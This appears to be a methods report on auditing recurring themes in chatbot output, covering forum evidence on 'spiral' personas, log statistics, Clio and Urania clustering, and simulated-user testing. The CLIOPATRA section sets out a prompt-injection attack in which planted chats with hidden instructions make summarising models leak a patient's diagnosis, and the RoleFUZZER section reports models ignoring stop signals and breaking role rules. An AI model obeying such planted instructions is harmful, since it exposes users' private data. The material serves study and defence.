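The evidence is weakest on whether users had asked for the spirals. Lopez found few transcripts, and in those the user had often begun with a "seed", a prompt intended to produce such a character, so the spirals that followed were not unasked. She tried a few seeds on the later ChatGPT 5, and about half of them worked.

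Lopez believes that GPT-4o also produced these characters without seeds. She cites users who were upset to find other people posting what they had thought were their own discoveries. This is some evidence that the theme arose independently, since people who had knowingly copied a prompt would have no reason to be surprised. But some of these users may have picked up the ideas from a forum and forgotten where they had read them.

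Duplicates are a serious problem here too. Users typically posted the same introduction in several forums, and by the summer chatbots were writing nearly all the text on some accounts. A search for "spiral" would therefore find an enormous number of posts, many of them chatbot text pasted in by the same people. One commenter on Lopez's post objected that it paid too little attention to what these people believed. Someone who thinks a chatbot is conscious and needs help has good reason to post its messages widely, so the number of posts depends on users' beliefs as well as on the model.

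Loupia (2026), in *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA*, gives a later and larger count, reporting that Lopez recorded about 10,000 cases in 2025 across Reddit, Discord, LinkedIn, Substack and X. Lopez's original post puts ChatGPT's daily users at 190 million, which would mean one case per 19,000 users. This ratio does not measure how common the theme is, because the 10,000 includes only people who posted publicly, and some of them may have used other chatbots. Loupia also dates the phenomenon to 2024, although Lopez had found almost no cases from that year.

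In *A Religion With No Church*, Brinsa (2026) relays a report from The Verge that Lopez found the pattern in thousands of conversations between people and chatbots. Lopez's 2025 post describes accounts and only a few transcripts. Unless she later obtained many more transcripts, the word "conversations" makes the evidence sound much stronger than it is, because a conversation would show who mentioned spirals first. Brinsa adds that many of the accounts drew little or no response from other people. That makes it less likely that users were all copying one another, though a few widely read seeds could still have spread the pattern.

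The last step in forum mining is to ask the people who complained for complete transcripts. The auditor can then find the first mention of the theme and check what came before it, including the character description and any saved memories, which a screenshot of a single reply doesn't show. According to Brinsa, a team led by researchers at Stanford studied the chat logs of 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Logs like these can show how a theme developed in individual cases, but not how common it is, because people who report harm aren't representative of all users.

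### Publicity, jokes and silence

Once newspapers report that a chatbot keeps mentioning goblins, people who had never noticed start to post about it. The European Medicines Agency warns that reports about a drug can jump for reasons unrelated to its safety, including unfounded publicity and a rapid increase in use after a launch. General publicity tends to raise complaints of every kind, so it helps to track the ratio of complaints about the theme to all complaints instead of the number of reports. This doesn't help when the publicity is about the theme itself, but the auditor can then find the first widely read article and analyse earlier posts separately.

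Jokes can have the same effect as press coverage. AI Dungeon players, for example, joke about characters who keep turning up in their stories. When a habit becomes a running joke, users post examples because they are funny, and some will prompt the model to produce more. The joke may still have started with a real habit, so the earliest posts, from before the joke had a name, are the most useful.

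Praise, like complaints, can mislead when users leave out their prompts. Wu and colleagues list two Reddit posts that praise the role-play writing of the Chinese model Kimi K3, but the author of at least one had used prompts meant to suppress stock phrases. An auditor who took such posts as evidence of the model's default style would credit the model with the effects of the user's prompts. A complaint on the code-sharing site GitHub about Claude's wordiness was much better documented, with prompts, sample outputs and scripts for repeating the comparison. But the user had mixed different settings for how much effort the model should make.

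The hardest problem to correct is that some users' experiences are missing from the reviews. Some Replika users presumably enjoyed the advances and had nothing to complain about, and the filter for negative reviews would have removed many of those who said so. Others may have been too embarrassed to describe a sexual conversation in a public review. Both gaps would make the theme look rarer than it was. With the spiral personas, the theme probably looks more common than it was, because the people who liked it most posted constantly.

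### Finding themes nobody thought to test

Reports work best when a problem is strange enough for one person to notice. In 1961 a doctor named McBride wrote to The Lancet to ask whether its readers had also seen limb malformations in babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide. Reports worked much less well for rofecoxib, a painkiller that raised the risk of heart attacks, because heart attacks are common and a doctor has little reason to blame any particular one on a drug. According to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a network of insurance claims and medical records could have revealed the problem about four years before the reports did.

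A tax assistant that talks about goblins is odd enough for users to post about, but one that mentions family a little too often probably isn't. The spiral users' posts also contained triangular alchemical symbols, which few testers would have thought to look for. Lopez found these symbols to be a good sign of this kind of persona, and anyone with access to chatbot responses could search for them.

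The auditor then needs to test the theme on fresh responses. Wu and colleagues recommend finding a pattern in one sample and measuring it in another. If the 40 complaints about the moon drew the auditor's attention to the detective, they can't also confirm that the detective has a fixation, because in any large collection of complaints some character will have an odd-looking cluster by chance.

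## Measuring themes in a developer's conversation logs

A developer can use telemetry, the measurements it takes from its own records of use, to check a complaint against millions of real responses. If someone has already named a theme, the developer can count how often it appears by persona, version and date. If nobody has, a model can summarise what each response contributed, and the developer can group similar summaries and look for groups with far more responses from one persona than from the others. Counting is much more reliable, so a theme found through grouping still needs to be counted.

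### Counting a known theme

For each response, the developer needs the persona, the model version, the date, the subject, the language and a code for the account. With these labels, the developer can compare groups of responses, as OpenAI did when it found that one personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The developer also needs everything the model received before it answered, including the system prompt, saved memories and earlier messages, because any of these may have prompted the theme.

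Removing the invited mentions takes two passes. A word search through everything the model received catches the obvious cases, such as a user who asks about boats. A second model then checks the rest for indirect invitations, such as a claim for a ferry ticket. It should do this before it sees the response, since knowing that the response mentions tides may bias it toward finding an invitation. It also has to check whether responses that never mention the theme were invited, because the unrequested rate is a share of all uninvited responses. A random sample of a few thousand is usually enough to estimate how many uninvited responses there are.

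Small errors in this filter can greatly distort the lift. Suppose it misses 5% of the 2,000 invited responses in the example of the bookkeeping assistant and the sea. Those 100 responses contain about 50 appropriate mentions under each persona. The assistant's rate rises only from 3% to 3.6%, but the other persona's triples from 0.3% to 0.9%, so the lift falls from 10 to 3.9.

If the assistant mentions the sea and the user asks why, the assistant's next mention is no longer unasked. The simplest rule is to stop counting a conversation once the theme has appeared in it. On a companion app, where one conversation may last for months, this rule discards most of the data. The developer could start counting again after a long gap, provided the earlier mention is no longer in the text that the model receives.

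### When the users change and the model does not

Suppose the bookkeeping assistant mentions the sea unasked in 5% of its answers about travel expenses and 0.5% of its answers about payroll. In May, 20% of the questions are about travel and the rest are about payroll, so the overall rate is 1.4%. In August, 60% are about travel, so the overall rate more than doubles to 3.2%, although the model is the same.

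The developer can correct for this by applying each month's rates to one fixed mix of subjects:

**adjusted rate = sum over subjects of (fixed share of the subject × unrequested rate within it)**

Weighted by May's mix, August's adjusted rate is 1.4% again. The same correction works for changes in the mix of languages, or of new and long-standing users, but only if the developer has recorded those details. It can't remove the effect of, say, a popular video that sends people with an unusual sense of humour to one persona.

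A new version is easier to study than a persona, because the developer can give the old and new versions to randomly chosen users on the same days. Without such a trial, comparing short periods just before and after the release at least limits how much the users can change. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made this kind of comparison with records from Anthropic's coding tool, using a sample from a period that straddled a model release, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). Even over a short period, people may give a new model different work just because it is new.

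Users choose their personas, so two personas rarely get the same questions. To control for differences between users, the developer can rerun a sample of logged prompts under another persona. This works only for the opening response, because users' later messages depend on what the model said first.

### How many responses are enough

If a theme occurs in a share *p* of responses, the chance that it is missing from *n* independent responses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a theme in 1 of 10,000 responses, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires:

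**(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 30,000**

Dividing 3 by the rate of a theme gives roughly the number of responses a developer must search to be fairly confident of finding at least one mention. Conversely, a developer who finds no mentions in 30,000 responses can be fairly confident that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000.

A single mention gives only a very rough estimate of how common a theme is. One mention in 30,000 responses is consistent with any rate from about 1 in 5,400 to 1 in 1.2 million. To measure the rate to within about 20%, the developer needs around 100 mentions, which would take about a million responses for a theme that appears once in every 10,000. If a persona has only 2.5% of the traffic, a random sample of all traffic would need 1.2 million responses to include 30,000 from that persona. The developer can avoid needing such a large sample by sampling each persona separately.

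These figures are correct only if every response is an independent chance to see the theme. Responses to the same user are not independent, because they share that user's saved memory, custom instructions and interests. In an extreme case, something in 1 of every 10,000 accounts makes the theme appear in every response to that user. If 30,000 responces come from 1,500 users with 20 responses each, the developer has only 1,500 independent chances to see the theme, and the probability of seeing it drops from 95% to 14%.

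Most cases are milder. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent responses like this:

**effective sample = responses ÷ (1 + (responses per user − 1) × correlation within users)**

With 20 responses per user and a correlation of 0.1 between responses to the same user, the 30,000 responses give about as much information as 10,300 independent ones. The logs mentioned earlier, from 19 people who reported harm from chatbots, are a sample of 19 for estimating how many users encounter a theme.

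The developer can take one response from each account, or keep every response and calculate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole accounts. However, some accounts are automated. When Anthropic studied Claude's traffic, it found a network of such accounts generating spam for search engines. A theme in their output might appear to come from many unrelated users.

### Finding overused words

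The developer can also search for words that one persona uses more than the others without naming any in advance. Dividing one frequency by the other, as the lift does, gives too much weight to rare words. Subtracting the frequencies gives too much weight to words like "the". A method called log-odds with a prior, which political scientists developed to compare the language of rival parties, deals with both problems:

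**score = (ln odds in A − ln odds in B) ÷ √(1/(a + p) + 1/(b + p))**

**odds in A = (a + p) ÷ (all words in A + P − a − p)**

The odds in B have the same form. *a* and *b* are the number of times the word occurs in each body of text. The prior, *p*, is the number of imaginary uses of the word that the developer adds to both, in proportion to how common the word is in a large background collection, and *P* is the total number of imaginary words. The top of the formula measures how much more common the word is in A than in B, and the bottom measures how much of that difference could be due to chance. The imaginary uses make the two bodies of text look more alike, so a rare word needs more real evidence before it stands out.

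The invented figures below are for two bodies of a million words each, with 100,000 imaginary words added to both.

| Word | Uses in A | Uses in B | Imaginary uses added to each | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harbour | 80 | 15 | 2 | 5.9 |
| bosun | 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| the | 50,500 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 1.6 |

Only "harbour" stands out. But the formula treats each use of a word as separate evidence, so one long sea story could produce most of the 80 uses. Counting a word at most once per account is safer. The developer should also ignore any word in a response that already appeared in the model's input, which removes many of the invited uses without anyone naming the theme.

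A score above 1.96 would occur by chance about 2.5% of the time. If the developer checks 5,000 words for each of seven personas, those 35,000 comparisons would produce about 875 false alarms, even if no persona has any unusual habits. Raising the threshold to about 4.7 would keep the chance of even one false alarm near 5%, and "harbour" would still pass, but the developer would miss weaker habits that are real. To keep more of those, the developer could instead divide the accounts into two halves, search one half and test the resulting shortlist on the other. About 22 of the 875 false alarms would pass 1.96 again, few enough to check by hand.

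With billions of words, even a difference too small for any user to notice will pass every threshold, so a high score doesn't mean that a habit matters.

### Grouping summaries with Clio

Word scores work poorly when a theme is spread over many words, as when the bookkeeping assistant mentions tides in one answer and anchors in the next. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Anthropic that groups conversations by meaning. Anthropic built the system, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, mainly to learn what people use Claude for. Using it to find the model's own habits would require changing nearly every step.

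| Step | What Clio does | Change needed to find the model's themes |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Takes whole conversations | Take single responses, with everything the model received before them |
| Summarise | Has a model answer a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done | Ask what subject, image or name the response introduced uninvited, and allow the answer "none" |
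| Group | Turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then puts nearby lists together | Put all personas into one pool before grouping |
| Describe | Has a model read samples from each group and write a title and summary | Ask for the shared image, leaving out the user's task |
| Explore | Arranges thousands of groups under broader headings, on a map that analysts can colour by other attributes | Colour the map by persona and version |

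Pooling the personas' responses before grouping them lets the developer compare personas, because grouping each persona's responses separately would produce different groups. Tamkin and colleagues made a similar comparison between languages and found, for example, that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to discuss care for the elderly. If a group called "nautical imagery" held 3% of one persona's responses and 0.3% of another's, the difference would be worth investigating.

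Analyzing single responses matters because Clio puts each conversation in only one group, so a long debugging session that mentions a goblin once would end up under debugging. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai span several topics, and that estimate covers only topics, not passing mentions.

Clio did well at the task it was designed for. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, it put 94% in the right category, against 5% for random guessing. An example run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so price is not much of an obstacle. But Anthropic warns that the accuracy figures apply to questions about topics and should not be cited for questions about the model's behaviour. A developer could test this use by adding a few hundred responses that mention tides and anchors to the sample and checking how many end up in a nautical group.

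The option to answer "none" is essential. Anthropic gives the example of a question about each user's attitude to running. If a user asks for book recommendations, Claude might conclude that they dislike running because reading is a stationary activity. A question that assumes every response contains an odd image would likewise lead to reports of odd images in responses that have none. In an Oxford University study, Anthropic withheld all the answers to one question because it strongly suspected that bad wording had produced misleading descriptions.

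The sizes of the groups are also poor measures of how common a theme is. Two runs on the same data give different groups, and one theme may be split between several of them just because the summaries used different words. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is and open-ended groups for understanding what each category contains. For a fixation, a developer would use the groups to discover the nautical theme, then ask a yes-or-no question about it for each conversation in a new sample.

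Clio is particularly weak at detecting names. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that Clio's instructions tell the summarising model to leave out proper nouns. This protects users, but it would also remove "Elias", the name language models often give to characters in their stories. The developer would do better to look for names with word scores, and to examine only those that occur across many accounts.

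### What group summaries can leak

Companion chats may contain sexual fantasies, illnesses and the names of other people, so a developer has good reason not to let staff browse them to look for recurring themes. Clio shows analysts only descriptions of groups of conversations. It tells the summarising model to omit private details, drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, gives the same privacy instruction to the model that describes each group, and uses another model to remove any description that still seems to contain private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final groups.

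Anyone who studies themes will want examples of the exact wording, which is the riskiest thing to release. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted recognisable strings, such as invented email addresses, in 3,000 synthetic conversations. When the group summaries quoted representative conversations, 50 of the 52 groups that contained planted strings (96.2%) leaked at least one. Only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings leaked, because each summary quoted so little, but this low overall rate does not protect the people who are quoted.

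Mehta then withheld groups of fewer than 25 conversations and deleted anything that looked like an email address, phone number or planted string. The leaks fell to zero, and the number of published groups fell from 54 to 32. The test was easy to pass because the filter was designed to recognise the planted strings. It would not have caught a description such as "the developer from Palo Alto". Quoting only the assistant's side wouldn't prevent leaks either, because assistants repeat what users tell them.

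In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) examined what a determined attacker could do. They ran their own copy of Clio on 1,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and added synthetic chats about a patient's illness, one at a time. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the diagnosis.

The attack exploits the minimum group size. If the minimum is 50, the attacker submits 49 copies of a fake chat that resembles the patient's and contains hidden instructions for the summarising models. Clio drops the fake group unless the patient's chat joins it and brings it to 50, in which case the hidden instructions direct the models to include the diagnosis in the published description.

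When Claude models ran the copy, the best version of the attack found the right diagnosis for 39% of patients, compared with 22% for an educated guess from the known facts. When the open Qwen models ran it, the attack found the right diagnosis for 81%. A more cautious attacker, who answered only when a published description matched the patient, answered for 65% of patients with Qwen and was right 98.4% of the time. With Claude, that attacker answered for 17% and was always right. The auditing model was supposed to catch these leaks, but across all the models tested it flagged none of 163 descriptions that gave away a diagnosis, and it gave more than half of them the top mark for privacy.

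Larger samples reduce the risk. With 100,000 conversations and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the cautious attack on the Claude version worked for only 2% of patients, though its answers were still always correct. Anthropic considers planted chats impractical on its real service, because an attacker would not know the sampling dates in advance and random sampling from so much traffic would pick up few of them. It also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from published results, and they failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design ahead of time.

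Anthropic's argument is fairly convincing for a service as large as Claude, but less so for a small companion app that analyses all of its conversations. Such an app would be much closer to the experiment, and an attacker such as a user's former partner might know far more about the user than one symptom.

The usual remedy is to raise the minimum group size, and Anthropic plans to raise its own substantially. This limits what an auditor can find. A theme in 1 of 10,000 conversations would appear about 25 times in a sample of 250,000, so a minimum of 50 would exclude it from the results even if the summarising model had identified every case.

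### A formal guarantee and its cost

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions. Urania, the system that Liu and colleagues built at Google, instead offers differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect what the system publishes. For any possible output:

**probability with the conversation ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ**

The same limit holds with the two swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. At ε = 1, adding or removing one conversation can make an output at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from that allowance.

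Urania groups the conversations with a method that adds random noise to the groups' centres. It also adds noise to each group's size and skips groups that seem too small. A model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. Finally, a model writes the group's summary using only the most frequent keywords, so instructions hidden in a fake chat can't reach that model directly.

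Each noisy step uses up part of a privacy budget, and the steps' ε values add up. The ε totals below include 1 for the group sizes and 1 for choosing the keyword list. Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-1M-Chat, a public dataset of a million conversations. They measured what share of the topics from a version without formal privacy also appeared in Urania's summaries.

| Privacy setting | ε for grouping | ε for keywords | Total ε | Share of topics covered |
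|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 17 | 72.3% |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 14 | 46.1% |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 8 | 27.1% |
| High | 2 | 1 | 5 | 7.8% |

Without noise, coverage was 90.7%. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. The formal guarantee is not very strict even at the strongest setting, ε = 5, since one conversation can still make an output up to 148 times as likely.

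A model acting as judge picked Urania's surviving summaries over the ordinary ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons. But it gave both kinds poor scores when it rated them separately, with averages below 1.4 out of 5.

For finding fixations, the keyword list may be a bigger obstacle than the noise. It has about 200 entries, chosen because they are common in the conversations. "Goblin" would probably not be among them, and Urania can't report a theme it has no keyword for. The privacy guarantee also applies only to single conversations. If a companion user has 100 conversations, the guarantee for that person's whole history is weaker, with an ε 100 times as large.

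Formal privacy reduces the leaks. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania with a very loose privacy setting (ε = 25), the cautious attacker's answers were right 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the models, compared with 100% against Clio. At ε = 50, they were right 58% to 100% of the time.

Counting a known theme is much easier. If each account contributes one response, a developer can publish the number of responses that mention the sea with ε = 1 by adding random noise, typically of about 1. That makes almost no difference to a count of 240 and not much to a count of 24. If each account could contribute 100 responses, the noise would have to be 100 times as large, making both counts unreliable. Taking one response per account therefore helps with privacy as well as independence.

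### Who can see the logs

Developers have different rules about who can read conversations. Anthropic says that Clio gives its employees no access to raw chats. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), which draws on leaked documents, reports that people at OpenAI read real ChatGPT prompts to improve the models, and that some of these prompts contain sensitive personal details. Human readers have an advantage in measuring themes because they can check whether the user raised the subject first. Anthropic acknowledges that its approach makes badly worded questions hard to catch, because nobody can compare Clio's groups with the conversations behind them.

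In 2026, Anthropic let METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford ask their own questions about samples of about 250,000 Claude conversations each. The researchers received only descriptions and counts of groups of conversations, which Anthropic's staff had reviewed first. The Oxford group studied Claude's behaviour and found that when Claude was eccentric, people tended to be more intellectually engaged. A study much like this one could find a fixation. But the samples left out business customers and everyone who reaches Claude through its developer interface, so they would have missed any companion app built on that interface. To find fixations in those apps, researchers would need to look in the operator's own logs.

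The assessor programmes announced in the autumn of 2026 may not give outside assessors access to users' conversations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR to assess the risks of its models, but Anthropic restricts its own employees' access to those conversations.

OpenAI announced its embedded assessment programme with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Assessors may receive checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems, among other things, according to an OpenAI list quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*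 (Mowshowitz, 2026). Conversations with ChatGPT's users aren't on the list, and OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work on whether models try to subvert human control during training, testing and use inside OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study the models' internal workings. Access to training records could help someone trace a fixation to its cause, but none of these projects surveys what ChatGPT says to the public.

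Public collections let an auditor read whole conversations. WildChat has about a million, which its creators gathered by offering free access to GPT models. Tamkin and colleagues found that it contains many requests for image-generation prompts, while LMSYS-1M-Chat has more conversations in which people test what a model can do. Neither is a good baseline for a companion app. In the Anthropic pilot, the mix of conversations mattered enough that some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

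An auditor can also ask users of any app to donate their chats, whether or not they have complained. To estimate how common a theme is, the auditor would have to invite a random sample of users, and even then those with the most intimate conversations would be the most likely to refuse.

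## Sampling a model from outside with neutral prompts

An auditor with no access to logs needs only an account with the product to generate new responses and count mentions of the theme in them. The auditor writes prompts that give the model no reason to raise the theme, sends each one many times, always in a fresh conversation, and runs the same prompts on other personas and versions to get a baseline. The auditor writes all the user messages, so few mentions have to be excluded because the user invited them.

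Suppose an auditor sends the same 1,000 questions about payroll, invoices and pensions to the bookkeeping assistant and to another persona. If the true rates are 3% and 0.3%, as before, the assistant would mention the sea about 30 times and the other persona about 3 times. Those counts give a lift of 10, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 33. With only 100 questions, a typical result would be three mentions from the assistant and none from the other persona. If the two personas were identical and produced three mentions in total, all three would still come from the assistant about one time in eight.

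### Prompts that leave the theme out

Some researchers use prompts with almost no content. For *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) wrote 36 openings without a topic, such as "Actually," and "Let's break this down." They collected 16,000 continuations from each of 16 open models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming or mathematics more than half the time. DeepSeek's models wrote about religion in 4.6% of samples, compared with less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS.

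Kwon and Zou left out the chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. With the template, the output was often just a question about what the user wanted to discuss. Leaving out the template is a poor way to study a persona model, because the template and the system prompt help produce the character.

A similar test can be run in any chat window. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) prompted 20 models to write about anything they wanted, 20 times each, and the models tended to return to the same abstract keywords. When models with a computer to work with got the same prompt, common subjects included the Mandelbrot set, the Game of Life and NASA missions. The subjects a model chooses therefore depend a good deal on the setting, and a model that often writes about fractals when given a free choice may never mention them in a recipe.

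Open invitations like these are useful for finding candidate themes. To test whether a theme is a fixation, the auditor needs ordinary tasks in which it would be out of place, with answers long enough to contain it. The auditor also needs to check the prompts for accidental invitations. Bookkeeping terms often contain them. For example, a question about sunk costs or an offshore account might lead any model to joke about ships.

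An auditor usually learns more from new prompts than from repeating old ones. If an auditor sends 30 prompts ten times each and the correlation between answers to the same prompt is 0.2, the 300 responses give about as much information as 107 independent ones. But with repeats, the auditor can see whether a theme comes up occasionally across all the prompts or nearly always in answer to a few. Those few prompts may invite the theme in a way the auditor overlooked.

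### Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen

Brzozowski and Chung (2026) used this method in *The Ghost Couple* to study the names models give to fictional experts. They tested nine Claude checkpoints (released versions), ten GPT checkpoints and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used three sets of 30 different prompts. The first set asked for a single expert, such as a marine biologist or the lead author of an imaginary paper, the second asked for two people, and the third asked for three. The reported rates are shares of the 30 responses to each set.

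When the prompt called for a single expert, Gemini used the name Aris Thorne in 93% of responses. When it called for two people, Gemini paired Thorne with Lena Petrova 37% of the time. The most common name from the GPT models was Elara Voss, which reached 23% of responses in one checkpoint. Voss had no regular partner, but Brzozowski and Chung ran the pair prompts on only five of the GPT models.

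The names Claude used most often were Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. The table gives their rates in answers to the pair prompts, in order of release. The last column uses the two names' separate rates to calculate how often they would appear together if they appeared independently.

| Claude checkpoint | Vasquez | Chen | Both | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 60% | 30% | 23% | 18% |
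| Opus 4 | 37% | 27% | 20% | 10% |
| Opus 4.1 | 23% | 20% | 13% | 5% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 27% | 23% | 10% | 6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 13% | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| Opus 4.6 | 13% | 3% | 3% | 0.4% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 7% | 3% | 3% | 0.2% |

Brzozowski and Chung describe the pairing as far above chance, but that isn't true for Sonnet 4, the checkpoint with the highest rate, because two names that common would appear together in 18% of responses by chance. The evidence is stronger across all nine checkpoints, where the names appeared together 26 times and chance would account for about 13. Even that comparison may exaggerate the link. A prompt that asks for a list of a department's staff leaves room for more names than one that asks for two co-authors, so both names would tend to appear in the same responses.

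In response to the prompts for three people, Opus 4 named Amara Okafor or Amara Okonkwo alongside the couple 20% of the time, while Sonnet 4 never did.

The prompts asked for a name without specifying one, and these names recurred in fields from oncology to robotics. But every prompt asked for an invented person, so it is unclear, as with the lighthouse stories, whether the names are a fixation.

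There is some evidence of the habit outside the test. On Zenodo, a public research archive, Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 papers attributed to two journals that do not exist. They searched by journal title rather than by author, and Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers. Liam Chen, a name that had not stood out in the tests, had 74, which weakens this evidence.

In 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, Brzozowski says that text containing these names is now flooding the internet and feeding back into the training of all models. If other developers' models learn the name Vasquez from the web, they will become a worse baseline to compare Claude against.

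### How much 30 responses can show

A rate of 23% in this study means 7 responses out of 30. Wilson's formula gives the range of true rates that could plausibly produce such a result:

**interval = (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)**

Here *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of responses and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 7 out of 30, the interval for the true rate is about 12% to 41%. For 70 out of 300 independent responses, it would be about 19% to 28%. For Gemini's 28 out of 30 (93%), it is about 79% to 98%.

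Sonnet 4.6 produced the couple in none of its 30 responses. Its true rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the same rule of thumb used for a search of logs (3 ÷ 30).

The fall from 23% in Sonnet 4 to 0% in Sonnet 4.6 is nevertheless probably real. If the two versions produced the couple equally often, all seven appearances would come from Sonnet 4 only about once in 190 tries. The timing of the fall is much less certain. Sonnet 4.5, released in between, produced the couple three times in 30, which is consistent with no change from Sonnet 4 and with no difference from Sonnet 4.6.

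Brzozowski and Chung also interpret differences that are too small to mean anything. They attribute a "bump" in Haiku 4.5 to incomplete suppression of the names, but the couple's rate there is 10%, the same as in Sonnet 4.5. The 3% rate in Opus 4.7 comes from a single response.

Vasquez's highest rate came from Sonnet 4 on the prompts for one expert. The rate is 66% in the paper's table of Claude checkpoints and rounded to 67% in a summary table, but it is 73% in the text, which would be two more responses out of 30. The 66% is the better figure to use because the same table has the results for the other checkpoints. It probably still overstates the true rate a little, because the highest of nine noisy results tends to be one that chance has pushed up. Running new prompts on the same checkpoint would correct for this.

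### Whether anyone suppressed the names

Brzozowski and Chung conclude that developers actively suppressed the names when they released new models. Their only evidence is that the names became less common, which changes in training data could also explain. A developer that replaces or rewrites its example stories may remove a name the model overuses without noticing.

Claude's default expert name had already changed once. Elena Rodriguez, an earlier default, appeared in 16% of Opus 4's single-expert responses and in none from Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Brzozowski and Chung describe this as a handoff from one generation's name to the next, and add that Priya replaced Elena as a first name in later Claude models. Either a ban on Elena or new training data could have caused this.

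The differences between Claude's product lines are also evidence against a company-wide ban on the name. Vasquez appeared in 66% of Sonnet 4's answers to the single-expert prompts and 6% of Sonnet 4.5's. But Opus 4.5, which came out about two months later, used the name in 30% of its answers, the same as Opus 4. It seems more likely that the differences came from each line's own training than from a ban, although Anthropic could have chosen to treat the lines differently.

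An outsider could look for deliberate avoidance by asking a model to choose a character's name from a shuffled list of ten similar names, including Elena Vasquez. A model that had only lost its preference for that name should choose it about one time in ten, while a model that Anthropic had trained to avoid it might choose it much less often. The test would need several hundred trials, and it might not detect that a developer had filtered the name out of the training data.

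### Simulated users

Some themes may appear only after several turns. Writing long conversations by hand is slow, so auditors often have a second model play the user and a third score the conversation. Most of these systems come from red-teaming, the practice of deliberately looking for a model's failures.

*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep to the rules of an assigned role. The name comes from fuzzing, which tests software by running it on many generated inputs and looking for failures. The five roles were a tutor, a financial adviser, a job interviewer, a villain in a game and an agent handling customer records. Each role had four rules, and Qwen3-32B, Gemma4-31B and Claude Haiku 4.5 each played all five roles.

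GPT-5-mini ran the tests. As planner, it chose from 64 combinations of four user goals, four user behaviors and four rules to put under pressure. As simulated user, it then held a conversation of up to eight turns with the tested model. A monitor checked each user message for plausibility before the tested model saw it, and had 16% of them rewritten. A judge scored every reply against all four rules, and the planner used the scores to choose the next scenarios.

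Each of the 15 pairings of model and role got 240 conversations. RoleFUZZER covered at least 89% of the combinations in its grid for every pairing. When Ghate and colleagues removed the grid and just asked for difficult users, the conversations covered 39% to 69%. The grid also led to 26% more types of failure.

The failures differed between models. As the villain, Qwen ignored the player's signals to stop in 58% of conversations and Gemma in 62%. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often broke character, in 73% of conversations. As the tutor, Qwen clearly broke the rule against doing the student's work in 83.6% of conversations.

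RoleFUZZER looks for broken rules, but an auditor could adapt it to look for themes by replacing the four rules with unrelated subjects, such as payroll and pensions, and having the judge record whether the model brought up the sea. Based on the coverage figures, this would probably test a wider range of users than asking a model to invent users.

The resulting rate would be badly biased, however. At the start, 45% of RoleFUZZER's conversations use variations of scenarios that have already produced failures, and by the end 60% do. This finds more failures efficiently but makes them look more common than they are. Only 15% of the conversations, or 36 per campaign, come straight from the starting material without targeting or steering. That is too few to rule out a true rate of 8%, even if the count were zero.

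### Petri and other automated auditors

Petri is an open tool that does similar work. Anthropic launched it in October 2025 and has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, with version 3.0 (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, May 2026). Meridian Labs' version history lists releases up to 3.0.9.

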